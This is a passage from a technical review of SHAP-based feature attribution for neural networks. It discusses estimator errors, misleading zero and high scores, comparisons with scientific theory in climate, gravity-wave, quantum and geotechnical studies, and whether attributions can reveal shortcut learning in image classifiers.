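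### Scores for pixels with no connection

The problems so far arise even with exact scores. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) report an apparently more basic failure in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*. They studied spiking networks, whose units send on/off pulses at successive time steps. The networks classified MNIST digits and could have weights of exactly 0, so some pixels had no connection to the hidden layer and couldn't affect the output.

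Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant according to SHAP if its score was above a threshold δ or below −δ. They then checked how many of these pixels had no connection:

| Sample size | Relevant pixels with no connection | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 4.7 s |
| 100,000 | 46% | 38.3 s |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 173.6 s |

The average of the three shares is 47%. Exact marginal SHAP values can't produce this result, because an unconnected pixel is a null player and so scores 0.

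The errors must therefore have another source, most likely the estimator. Kar and colleagues used the SHAP package, but they don't report the explainer, the background sample or the value of δ. KernelSHAP is a plausible cause, because it fits the scores of all pixels together, so sampling errors can affect the scores of unconnected pixels. The error rate falls with larger samples, which is consistent with this explanation. An explainer that masks pixels in groups could also give an unconnected pixel part of its group's credit.

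Other estimators wouldn't make this mistake. Permutation sampling gives an unconnected pixel exactly 0 in every order if it uses the same background rows before and after switching the pixel. DeepSHAP also gives 0, because it multiplies by the pixel's weights, which are 0. Kar and colleagues blame the mistake on SHAP treating the network as a black box, but permutation sampling does the same.

The study is still a useful warning about thresholds. An analyst can measure the noise by adding a few inputs that the network ignores and estimating their scores in the same way. The network might not use a real feature whose score is no larger than theirs.

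Kar and colleagues propose computing an abductive explanation instead, which is a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction and never includes an unconnected pixel. The pixels in the set are not ranked. For networks whose weights were all 0 or 1, the explanations contained 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels on average. Finding one took three to eight minutes with the faster of two methods and about 6 to 11 hours with the slower one.

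### High, low and zero scores

A score of exactly 0 on all the real data doesn't prove that the network ignores a feature, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed with data that lie on a ring. A smaller example also works. Suppose the data consist of four equally likely inputs, and the network computes

f = x1·(4·x2² − 1)

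With the marginal value function, the SHAP values are:

| Input | Output | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On all four inputs the output is −x1, but x1 has a global score of 0 and x2 has 0.5. The marginal value function produces these scores because it also uses inputs such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data and give an output of 3. At (1, 0), x1 adds 1 if it comes before x2 and −1 if it comes after, so its contributions cancel. The conditional value function avoids these inputs and gives x1 all the credit.

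A high score, like that of x2, therefore supports only a limited conclusion. If an exact marginal score isn't 0, the output must change with the feature for at least some of the inputs used in the calculation, though those inputs may be combinations that never occur in practice. An estimated score must also be clearly larger than the noise to show this. With the conditional value function, even a high exact score doesn't show it, because the score can come entirely from a correlation with another feature.

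To make a low score more informative, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, then using the shuffled rows both as the background sample and as the inputs to explain. These inputs then also include the unusual combinations. In the example, x1 and x2 both score 0.5 after shuffling, so x1 no longer looks useless.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider networks with d features and outputs between 0 and 1. They prove that if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature approximates the network with a mean squared error below d²·ε on the same distribution. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error.

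The guarantee is weak unless the score is tiny. With 20 features and a score of 0.001, the bound on the squared error is 0.4, which is useless because always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25. The score would have to be 0.000025 to bring the bound down to 0.01. For a feature whose score is low but not this close to 0, removing the feature and measuring how much the predictions change is safer.

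Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's score is exactly 0 at every combination of the values that the features take separately, the network's output doesn't depend on that feature at any of those combinations. They include all the real data.

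## Checking a network against known science

Scientists often want a high score to show more than that the feature affects the network's output. They train networks on phenomena they partly understand, and when the feature ranking matches what they already know, they infer that the network has learned the right relations. How well the match supports this inference depends on how they compare the two.

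### The procedure

A careful check has four steps:

1. Before computing any scores, write down which features should matter and whether each should raise or lower the output.
2. Compute the global ranking and the sign of each effect.
3. Compare both with the list.
4. Test the result without SHAP, either by changing inputs and running the network or by retraining it without some of the features.

Predicting the top features and their signs before seeing the ranking prevents researchers from stretching a theory to fit the result. Suppose theory picks out three of ten features. A random ranking would put those three at the top once in 120 times, and would also get all three signs right once in 960 times, so luck is a poor explanation for a match that the researchers predicted. But if they look at the ranking first and then search for reasons why its top three features should matter, they will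 probably find some.

Even a predicted match can mislead if the researchers built it into the model. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a network that corrects hardness measurements of steel. The network predicts a correction q, and the final output is the apparent hardness divided by √(1 + q). Apparent hardness gets 57% of the attribution, but one would expect a large share from the formula alone, whatever the network had learned. The paper states that SHAP "is not evidence of a physical mechanism".

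*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues more generally that even a perfectly accurate network with a perfectly faithful explanation would not show how a phenomenon works. Accuracy compares the network's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the network, so neither is a comparison with the mechanism itself. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory, systems of known structure or experiments on the phenomenon. This is a serious obstacle to discovering new science from a ranking. It matters less when researchers use existing science to judge a network, but they still have to rule out other reasons why the ranking might match the science.

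### Vertical fluxes over the Gulf Stream

Many climate models divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 km wide, which is too coarse to show weather fronts or narrow bands of sloping convection. These motions carry heat, moisture and momentum up and down, so the model needs an estimate of their effect. In *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) trained a network to estimate it.

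The data came from a 30-year simulation with 14 km cells over the North Atlantic, averaged to a resolution of about 100 km. This gave nearly ten million columns of air from the Gulf Stream region. The network's 244 inputs include temperature, moisture, winds and horizontal gradients at 22 heights. It predicts four vertical fluxes at each height and explains 50% to 80% of their variance at the heights where the fluxes matter most.

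Ismaili and colleagues used DeepExplainer, the SHAP package's version of DeepSHAP, with 2,000 background samples and 1,000 explained samples. They repeated the calculation for ten random draws of the data, using the same network each time. This tested for sampling noise but not for whether the attributions would change if the network were retrained.

They also ran ablation experiments, training new networks on different groups of features. As Ismaili and colleagues explain, SHAP divides up the predictions of an existing network, while ablation measures how well a new network can learn the task without certain inputs. The two can disagree in either direction:

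- Suppose x1 and x2 are identical standard normal features and the network computes (x1 + x2)/2. Each has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.40, but retraining without x1 costs nothing because the new network can use x2.
- In the earlier example with output 0.1·a + 4·b, where b is rarely 1, mean absolute SHAP ranks a above b. But retraining without b raises the average squared error by 0.158, compared with 0.010 for a.

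Ablation and SHAP gave conflicting results for the climate network. In the ablation experiments, adding vertical velocity as the last group of features improved performance by about 20% for every flux. Divergence, which measures how quickly the horizontal winds spread apart, was also particularly useful. Yet the SHAP scores were fairly small for vertical velocity and extremely small for the divergence terms.

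Vertical velocity has a low average score because, like b in the example, its large effects are rare. Its SHAP values are largest during organised heavy rain, which makes up only about 0.3% of the samples but has by far the largest fluxes.

For divergence, Ismaili and colleagues only speculate that the network gives more weight to correlated features, such as moisture and vertical velocity. The ablation and SHAP results may not conflict, because the ablation experiments measured the benefit of divergence in networks that had neither moisture nor vertical velocity, while SHAP explained a network that had both. Removing only the divergence terms from the full feature set and retraining would settle whether they conflict, but the experiments added groups of features to a basic set.

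They had suspected from the start that vertical velocity was too informative, and they did follow up that result. The SHAP ranking alone would have given them little reason to do so. They compared the distribution of vertical velocity in the averaged data with that from a simulation that really had 110 km cells. The strongest updraughts were more than twice as strong in the averaged data, while the temperatures were almost identical. Averaging the fine simulation had evidently left traces of small-scale motion that an ordinary climate model would lack, so they advise against using vertical velocity as an input.

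### Comparing signs with theory

To find the direction of each effect, Ismaili and colleagues used

M = average of sign(x − μ) · φ(x)

where μ is the feature's mean and φ(x) is its SHAP value. M is positive if above-average values of the feature tend to raise the output. For a linear model with independent features, it is the mean absolute SHAP with the sign of the coefficient. But it can miss an effect that has no single direction. If the output is x² and x is standard normal, M is 0 even though the mean absolute SHAP is 0.97.

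Several attributions had the sign expected from theory. Low surface pressure, more energy available for convection and cold northerly winds near the surface all raised the predicted likelihood of upward fluxes. These results are modest evidence that the network learned real relationships, although correlations in the weather data could produce the same signs.

One sign was surprising because warm air above cold air went with upward moisture fluxes, which such a stable arrangement should normally suppress. Ismaili and colleagues suggest that stability may prevent ordinary upright convection and so allow sloping convection. This is possible, but if theory can explain either sign, agreement with theory shows very little. If they are right, the reversed relationship should be strongest in weather that favours sloping convection. They had already sorted the data into five weather regimes, so they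 could easily test this by comparing the relationship across regimes.

### Momentum from mountain waves

Wind blowing over mountains creates gravity waves, in which displaced air bobs up and down. The waves travel mainly upward and deposit momentum where they break. In *Interpretable Neural Networks to Predict Momentum Fluxes of Orographic Gravity Waves*, Haslauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the momentum these waves carry at 37 heights. The 153 inputs were temperature and three wind components at each height, plus five numbers describing the terrain. The training data covered 2024, and the test data covered 36 days of 2022. The networks explained between 56% and 72% of the variance in the test data, depending on which waves and terrain were included.

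According to theory, terrain should matter because it creates the waves, and the wind at and below a given height should matter because it determines whether the waves reach that height.

The mean absolute SHAP values matched these predictions. Terrain and east–west wind had the highest scores. The east–west flux depended mainly on east–west wind and the north–south flux on north–south wind, especially at the same height and just below it. The results were similar for four networks trained on different waves or regions, so they probably aren't an accident of one training run. The main text doesn't name the explainer or describe the background sample.

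Haslauer and colleagues take the match as a sign that the networks learned physically meaningful relationships. But part of the match comes from how they calculated the fluxes. They multiplied the waves' wind disturbance in each direction by the vertical velocity at the same height and averaged the product. A network could therefore depend on winds at the same height without having learned how waves travel. The scores for lower heights are more informative, but winds at neighbouring heights are usually similar, so a network can use one in place of another.

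Winds above the height of the prediction also received credit. Haslauer and colleagues mention wind shear, secondary waves and correlations without a causal link as possible reasons, but they don't test them. They also found a correlation of 0.98 between two terrain features, slope and variation in height, so their relative ranking means little. The comparison used only the size of the SHAP values, so it didn't test whether the effects had the right direction.

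Two tests would check more directly whether the networks have learned the physics of the waves. If they have learned that mountains create the waves, replacing the terrain inputs for a column over the Andes with those of flat land should remove most of the predicted flux. If they have learned that the waves travel upward, changing the wind above a given height should hardly affect the flux below it. Without such tests, the rankings make the networks plausible but are only weak evidence that they learned this physics.

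### Choosing measurements for quantum entanglement

García-Velo, Puebla and colleagues (2026), in *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability*, used their rankings to choose inputs for new networks. The networks classified the entanglement of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, from the average results of a set of measurements. Qubits are entangled when their shared state cannot be reduced to a separate state for each. For each qubit, a measurement setting specifies an axis (x, y or z) or leaves the qubit unmeasured, which gives 15 settings for two qubits and 63 for three.

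For each type of state, they trained 10 or 20 networks and ran DeepExplainer repeatedly on each. They ranked the settings by mean absolute SHAP within each network and added up the points each setting earned for its rank. They then retrained networks on fewer and fewer settings. In the table, a pure state is one that physicists can describe completely, and a mixed state is a random mixture of pure states.

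| States | Networks | Runs per network | Background samples | Explained samples | Accuracy with fewer settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two qubits, pure | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | high until about 3 remain |
| Two qubits, mixed | 10 | 75 | 3,600 | 400 | 90% with the top 9 |
| Three qubits, pure | 20 | 60 | 1,800 | 180 | similar for any order of removal |
| Three qubits, mixed | 20 | 25 | 5,000 | 1,000 | nearly perfect with the top 4 |

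Theory gives an exact test for entanglement in pure states of two qubits. If one qubit is measured along x, y and z, the squares of the three averages sum to 1 when the qubits are not entangled and to less than 1 when they are. These three settings are therefore enough to detect entanglement, and networks retrained on only these three stayed accurate.

SHAP didn't identify them. In all ten original networks, it ranked the three settings for one of the qubits among the bottom seven of 15. The rankings also differed between networks, with the joint measurement of both qubits along z third in one and last in another.

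The networks' nearly perfect accuracy suggests that they had still learned about entanglement. Measurements of a pure state contain so much redundant information that many different sets of settings work. Even networks trained on five randomly chosen settings reached about 93% accuracy. The SHAP scores described how networks used all 15 settings together, not which settings would be enough on their own.

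García-Velo and colleagues first tried to test the rankings by masking inputs in a trained network. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they masked a few settings, but networks retrained without those settings did well. Masking tests how a trained network responds to unfamiliar input values, so finding out whether the remaining inputs contain enough information requires retraining.

The rankings were more useful for mixed states of two qubits, which have less redundancy. The settings fell into the same six blocks of similar importance in every network. Networks retrained on the highest-ranked settings did better than those retrained on random settings, and networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked settings did little better than chance.

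Surprisingly, measurements along z had different scores in this ranking from those along x and y, even though entanglement doesn't depend on the choice of axes. When García-Velo and colleagues rotated the states so that the axes changed places, the pattern moved with them. They conclude that the way they represent the states influences the scores. A likely cause is that they built the states from uniformly distributed random numbers, which don't treat all axes alike. Normally distributed numbers would, so repeating the analysis with them would test this explanation.

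The best evidence of learning in these three studies comes from mixed states of three qubits. García-Velo and colleagues labelled these states with a known rule, which compares certain weighted sums of measurements with thresholds. The three top-ranked blocks contained exactly the measurements in the rule, and the networks' decision boundaries also matched it. Because the labels came from this rule and the states from a restricted family, the result shows that the networks recovered the rule but does not show that they learned to recognise entanglement in general.

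### Rules that should hold for every input

A ranking describes averages, but some scientific rules should have no exceptions. For example, stronger shaking should never make the ground less likely to slide in an earthquake. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, tested such rules on models that predict whether liquefied ground will slide towards a river bank or another open edge. The models were tree-based, not neural networks, and used four features from 7,291 sites affected by the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

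The rules were:

- A: Predict no sliding where groundwater is more than 5 m deep.
- B: Never predict a lower risk when shaking is stronger and everything else is the same.
- C: Predict no sliding more than 2.5 km from an open edge if peak acceleration is below 0.35 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.
- D: Follow rule C at least where the ground is almost flat.

Kumar used formal verification to check these rules for every input in a given range. He translated each model into a logical formula and used a solver to search for an input that broke a rule. The solver either returns such an input or proves that none exists. Some of the models had constraints that forced the predicted risk to rise or fall steadily with particular features.

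| Model | Accuracy | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | none |
| Boosted trees with constraints on three features | 69.3% | B |
| Additive model | 80.1% | none |
| Additive model with a constraint on shaking | 70.5% | B |
| Additive model with constraints on all four features | 67.2% | B, C and D |

At one site with groundwater 5.65 m deep, the unconstrained boosted trees predicted a 91% probability of sliding, which violates rule A. On the log-odds scale, the SHAP values were 1.67 for distance to an open edge, 0.61 for shaking and 0.52 for slope. Groundwater depth should have ruled out sliding, but its SHAP value was −0.12, the smallest in magnitude.

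Kumar rightly concludes that SHAP can't replace formal verification, but the SHAP values correctly show that deep groundwater barely lowered the predicted risk. An engineer who knew rule A could recognise this as a problem, but one who looked only at the top features would find the prediction reasonable.

SHAP helped reveal violations of rule B. In a dependence plot, the SHAP values for shaking decreased as shaking rose from 0.42 to 0.52 g, when they should have increased. But a plot covers only the inputs in the sample, so it can't prove that a rule always holds. Even dense sampling can miss violations. A grid of 1.6 billion inputs contained no violation of rule C, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds.

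That violation matters little in practice, since it occurs in a strip only 5 m wide, where the model gives a probability of just 54%. The violations of rule B are more worrying because they appeared in all 120 soil profiles that Kumar checked. Kumar treats the constrained models' lower accuracy as a trade-off for physical consistency. It's also possible that shaking is a proxy for something the four features don't measure, such as soil type. Even a model that satisfied all four rules could be wrong, because it could still break rules that nobody tested.

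Researchers can use the same approach for neural networks, but it requires more computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking whether a network's output always rises with a feature is as hard as checking whether the network is robust to small changes in its input. Existing network verifiers can therefore check both properties, although the problem is harder for networks with smooth sigmoid units than for ReLU networks.

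*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that detects wildfires in infrared images. The rule was that making a fire brighter should never lower the network's confidence below its starting value. For each combination of background and fire, only the brightness varied, and the solver settled every case in under five minutes. The results apply only to those combinations, and the rule still allows confidence to rise and then partly fall. Verification became much harder when the fire's position and blur could also vary. That made four varying quantities, compared with the climate network's 244 inputs.

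## Looking for shortcuts

An auditor wants to know whether a network uses something it shouldn't, such as a scanner mark, an artefact of data collection, or a stand-in for a protected trait like sex or race. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not where people want to use the network.

Shortcuts can make a network look much better than it is. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), researchers trained a network on chest radiographs from two hospital systems. Its AUC (the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it) was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from elsewhere. Pneumonia was so much more common in one of the two systems that ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

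An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it without a ranking, for example by adding a hospital's mark to an image and running the network again. A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find, because someone has to notice it in the explanations first.

### Chest radiographs and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs very accurately, but many of the teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. Their negative images came from a single American hospital, and their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, so any systematic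 difference between the two collections predicted the label perfectly.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, the continuous counterpart of marginal SHAP, with negative training images as the background. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

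DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspected shortcuts. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million) and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. For each image, at most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a larger effect. Positive images tended to show the shoulders at the upper border, and moving the shoulders there in a negative image raised its log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual examples, but they are better evidence than the heat maps because they measure how the suspected shortcuts change the output.

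The heat maps helped DeGrave and colleagues choose what to test. But they inspected the maps image by image, without a global ranking of pixels, and a letter or an arrow is easy for a person to recognise.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to people who don't know about it. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to images of one class, using hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. For attribution methods, they tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not SHAP.

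They first checked that the networks used the shortcut. Adding it to an image from another class had to change the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time. For the sound networks used for comparison, this had to happen less than 10% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity scores for integrated gradients, where 1 means identical, were:

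| Images | Network that uses the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand radiographs | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee radiographs | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the network used it. But for the dogs, they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network ignored it, so someone who relied on them would raise false alarms. None of the four methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

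In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some had received a warning about possible shortcuts. Among those who had the warning and saw SmoothGrad heat maps, the median rating was 4 for the sound network and 3 for the flawed one. Only people who had both the warning and scores for named concepts conclusively rejected the flawed network, with a median rating of 2.

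Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two networks' heat maps for images without the shortcut, since an unsuspecting auditor may have only such images. For integrated gradients and the tag, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their scale. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. This is plausible, because a difference between two maps doesn't show a viewer what is wrong, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two sound networks would be. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for unknown shortcuts and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some explanation methods.

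### Planted shortcuts and Shapley scores

More recent experiments include Shapley methods. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested Gradient SHAP, an implementation of expected gradients, on networks that distinguish cats from dogs. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training data. For a second group, they put it on half of each, and for a third they left it out. The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that these networks had learned the shortcut.

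If Gradient SHAP reflected this difference, it should have scored the watermark much higher in the first group than in the second. But in all three groups, it gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average pixel. Across the first two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 68% of the variation in the area's relative importance. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained only 2%.

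Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that darker pixels had higher values. The networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it. A likely reason is that the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline. If the baseline is close to 0, pixels with high values tend to get high scores whatever the network has learned.

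These scores aren't necessarily wrong about the networks. A network that has seen watermarks on both cats and dogs may need to compensate for the brighter pixels, and so respond to them. But a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut. It would be better to treat the whole watermark as one feature and measure how much removing it changes the output, although an auditor can do this only after suspecting the watermark.

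A missing mark can also be a shortcut. In the first group, the absence of a watermark was evidence for a cat, yet the empty area got only average importance. Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar asymmetry in text, where attribution located sentiment they had inserted but not deletions.

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted rarer shortcuts in classifiers that receive an image together with a text. In a set of handwritten digits, a small corner mark indicated a 0 in 2% of inputs, and in another test a line of text revealed the digit. In a set of chest radiographs, a hospital mark indicated an abnormal image in 6% of studies. They tested whether an unusual division of credit between image and text could distinguish predictions that followed a shortcut from ordinary ones. They also used the Jaccard index to measure how well the highlighted pixels matched the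 planted mark.

| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, radiographs | Overlap with mark, digits | Overlap with mark, radiographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | not available | not available |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

InterSHAP, which is also based on Shapley values, detected the shortcuts almost perfectly but couldn't locate them, so KernelSHAP's weak results don't count against Shapley values in general. InterSHAP scores the image and the text as wholes and reports their interaction separately, while KernelSHAP scores small parts of the input, and those scores have to be added up.

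The last row is the method that Hasić and colleagues propose. It searches for a small edit that changes the prediction, then uses the edited input as the baseline for a game between image and text. In one case, removing the corner mark changed the prediction from 0 to 7, the digit shown. The tests used only 10 or 15 candidate inputs per group. Because the method looks for unusual predictions, it could also miss a shortcut that the network uses most of the time.

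### How a shortcut escapes a ranking

Even with exact scores, a shortcut can fall far down a global ranking if its credit is spread over many pixels. If a tag raises the output by 2 and its 400 pixels share the credit equally, each pixel scores only 0.005. A blurred background is even harder to find, because blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels and no single feature in the ranking represents it.

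Correlated features can hide a shortcut in a table of data too. Suppose h1, h2 and h3 all reveal which hospital treated a patient, g is a genuine sign of disease, and the network computes

f = 0.3·(h1 + h2 + h3) + 0.4·g

Each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the three hospital features are always equal, and g, the genuine sign, is independent of them. The marginal scores are 0.3 for each hospital feature and 0.4 for g, so g ranks first. If the hospital were a single feature, it would score 0.9 and rank first. Stand-ins for a protected trait can split credit in the same way. Retraining can also make correlated features swap ranks, so a fairness audit of the next version may identify a different stand-in.

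A shortcut may also matter for only a few inputs, and mean absolute SHAP ranks rare effects low even when they are large. A summary plot could show these effects, but only if the explained sample includes them. If the shortcut appears in 2% of inputs, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it.

A model's owner can also deliberately make explanations of this kind misleading.

### Finding candidates without a ranking

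Some methods look for shortcuts in groups of explanations. SpRAy clusters the heat maps of many inputs, in the hope that inputs where the network uses a shortcut will end up together. The heat maps are not Shapley values. They come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy with little data and very strong shortcuts. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few examples went against the shortcut. These difficult conditions are common in medicine, where data are scarce.

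Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for shortcuts in the data, without explaining a neural network. They study encrypted internet traffic, where classifiers are trained to identify the app or malware that sent a packet. They calculate how much information each field in a packet, such as an address or a time stamp, gives about the label, adjusted for chance. They then use knowledge of network protocols to judge whether the highest-ranked fields are likely to be shortcuts. They applied the method to 19 public data sets.

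Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must share information with the label, and so should appear near the top of their list. This doesn't always follow, because some features are informative only in combination, as in the exclusive-or function. The list also can't show whether a particular network uses a field. To check this, they hide or transform the field and measure how the classifier's performance changes.

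### Auditing concepts

Concepts such as "ruler", "sex" or "scanner setting" are easier to audit than scattered pixels. ConceptSHAP assigns Shapley values to concepts that an algorithm finds, but an auditor can also supply a list of suspected shortcuts. However, a network may encode a concept without using it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research which found that clinical models often encoded age or sex, but that this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

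Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to distinguish the two by following each concept through the network's layers. For each layer, their method works as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations for a few hundred inputs, along with each input's label and concepts.
2. Find the weighted combination of concepts and label that varies most closely with a combination of activations. Subtract this pattern and repeat.
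3. Divide the variance that each combination explains. The concept or label with the largest weight goes first and gets everything it can explain, including what it shares with others. The next gets only what it adds.
4. Report each concept's total share, the label's share, and the share that remains unexplained.

A concept that is large in early layers but disappears before the output is probably encoded and not used.

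Step 3 is the main difference from Shapley values, which average over all orders and so split shared variance. Rane and colleagues compared ICON with seven alternatives on simulated images with known concept importance. One alternative was Shapley R², which divides the variance that a linear regression on the concepts explains. In the two layers before the output, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative. At the output, ICON was slightly worse than the best alternative, with an error of 0.15 against 0.14.

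ICON's rule works well when the network uses one of two correlated concepts, but it can be misleading when the network uses both. Suppose the output is x1 + x2, and the two concepts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The rule attributes 95% of the output's variance to whichever concept comes first and 5% to the other. Since their true weights are equal, the order depends on sampling noise.

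Rane and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a skin-cancer data set by adding the outline of a microscope lens to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images. As the shortcut became more common in training, its share of the explained variance at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. In a network trained without the lens, the share stayed below 1%, even when the lens was strongly correlated with melanoma in the audit data. A linear probe, which checks whether a simple model can read the concept from a layer, gave the lens up to 12%. This is good evidence that ICON can detect a suspected shortcut, but the experiment didn't include SHAP or any other Shapley method.

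ICON also can't detect a concept that isn't on the list. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing, but it may also mean that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly.

### What an audit should add

An audit should include counterfactual inputs, which differ from real ones only in the suspected shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this without access to the network's weights. Its method finds images that show a named concept, masks the part where the concept appears, and measures the change in output. The paper reports that in several captioning models, a tie or a toaster led to captions about men, and a cake or a hair dryer to captions about women. Masking can disturb a network, so an auditor should also change random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

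Testing a network on data from another source can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to list, but a network can pass this test and still use a shortcut that works in both sources. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both data sets, a classifier can exploit it in both. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative images.

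Retraining without the feature shows how much of the accuracy depends on it. If accuracy hardly changes, the new network may have learned the task properly or may have found a substitute for the feature, so the auditor should repeat the other tests on the new network. When the feature isn't a separate input, the auditor can balance the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Delzer and Bender warn that validation data often contain too few counterexamples to the shortcut to identify the best retrained network.

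Rane and colleagues checked a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON had pointed to sex as a shortcut. When they retrained the network on a subsample balanced so that sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, but some of the drop could come from less training data. Retraining on an equally small subsample that kept the link between sex and drinking would show how much.
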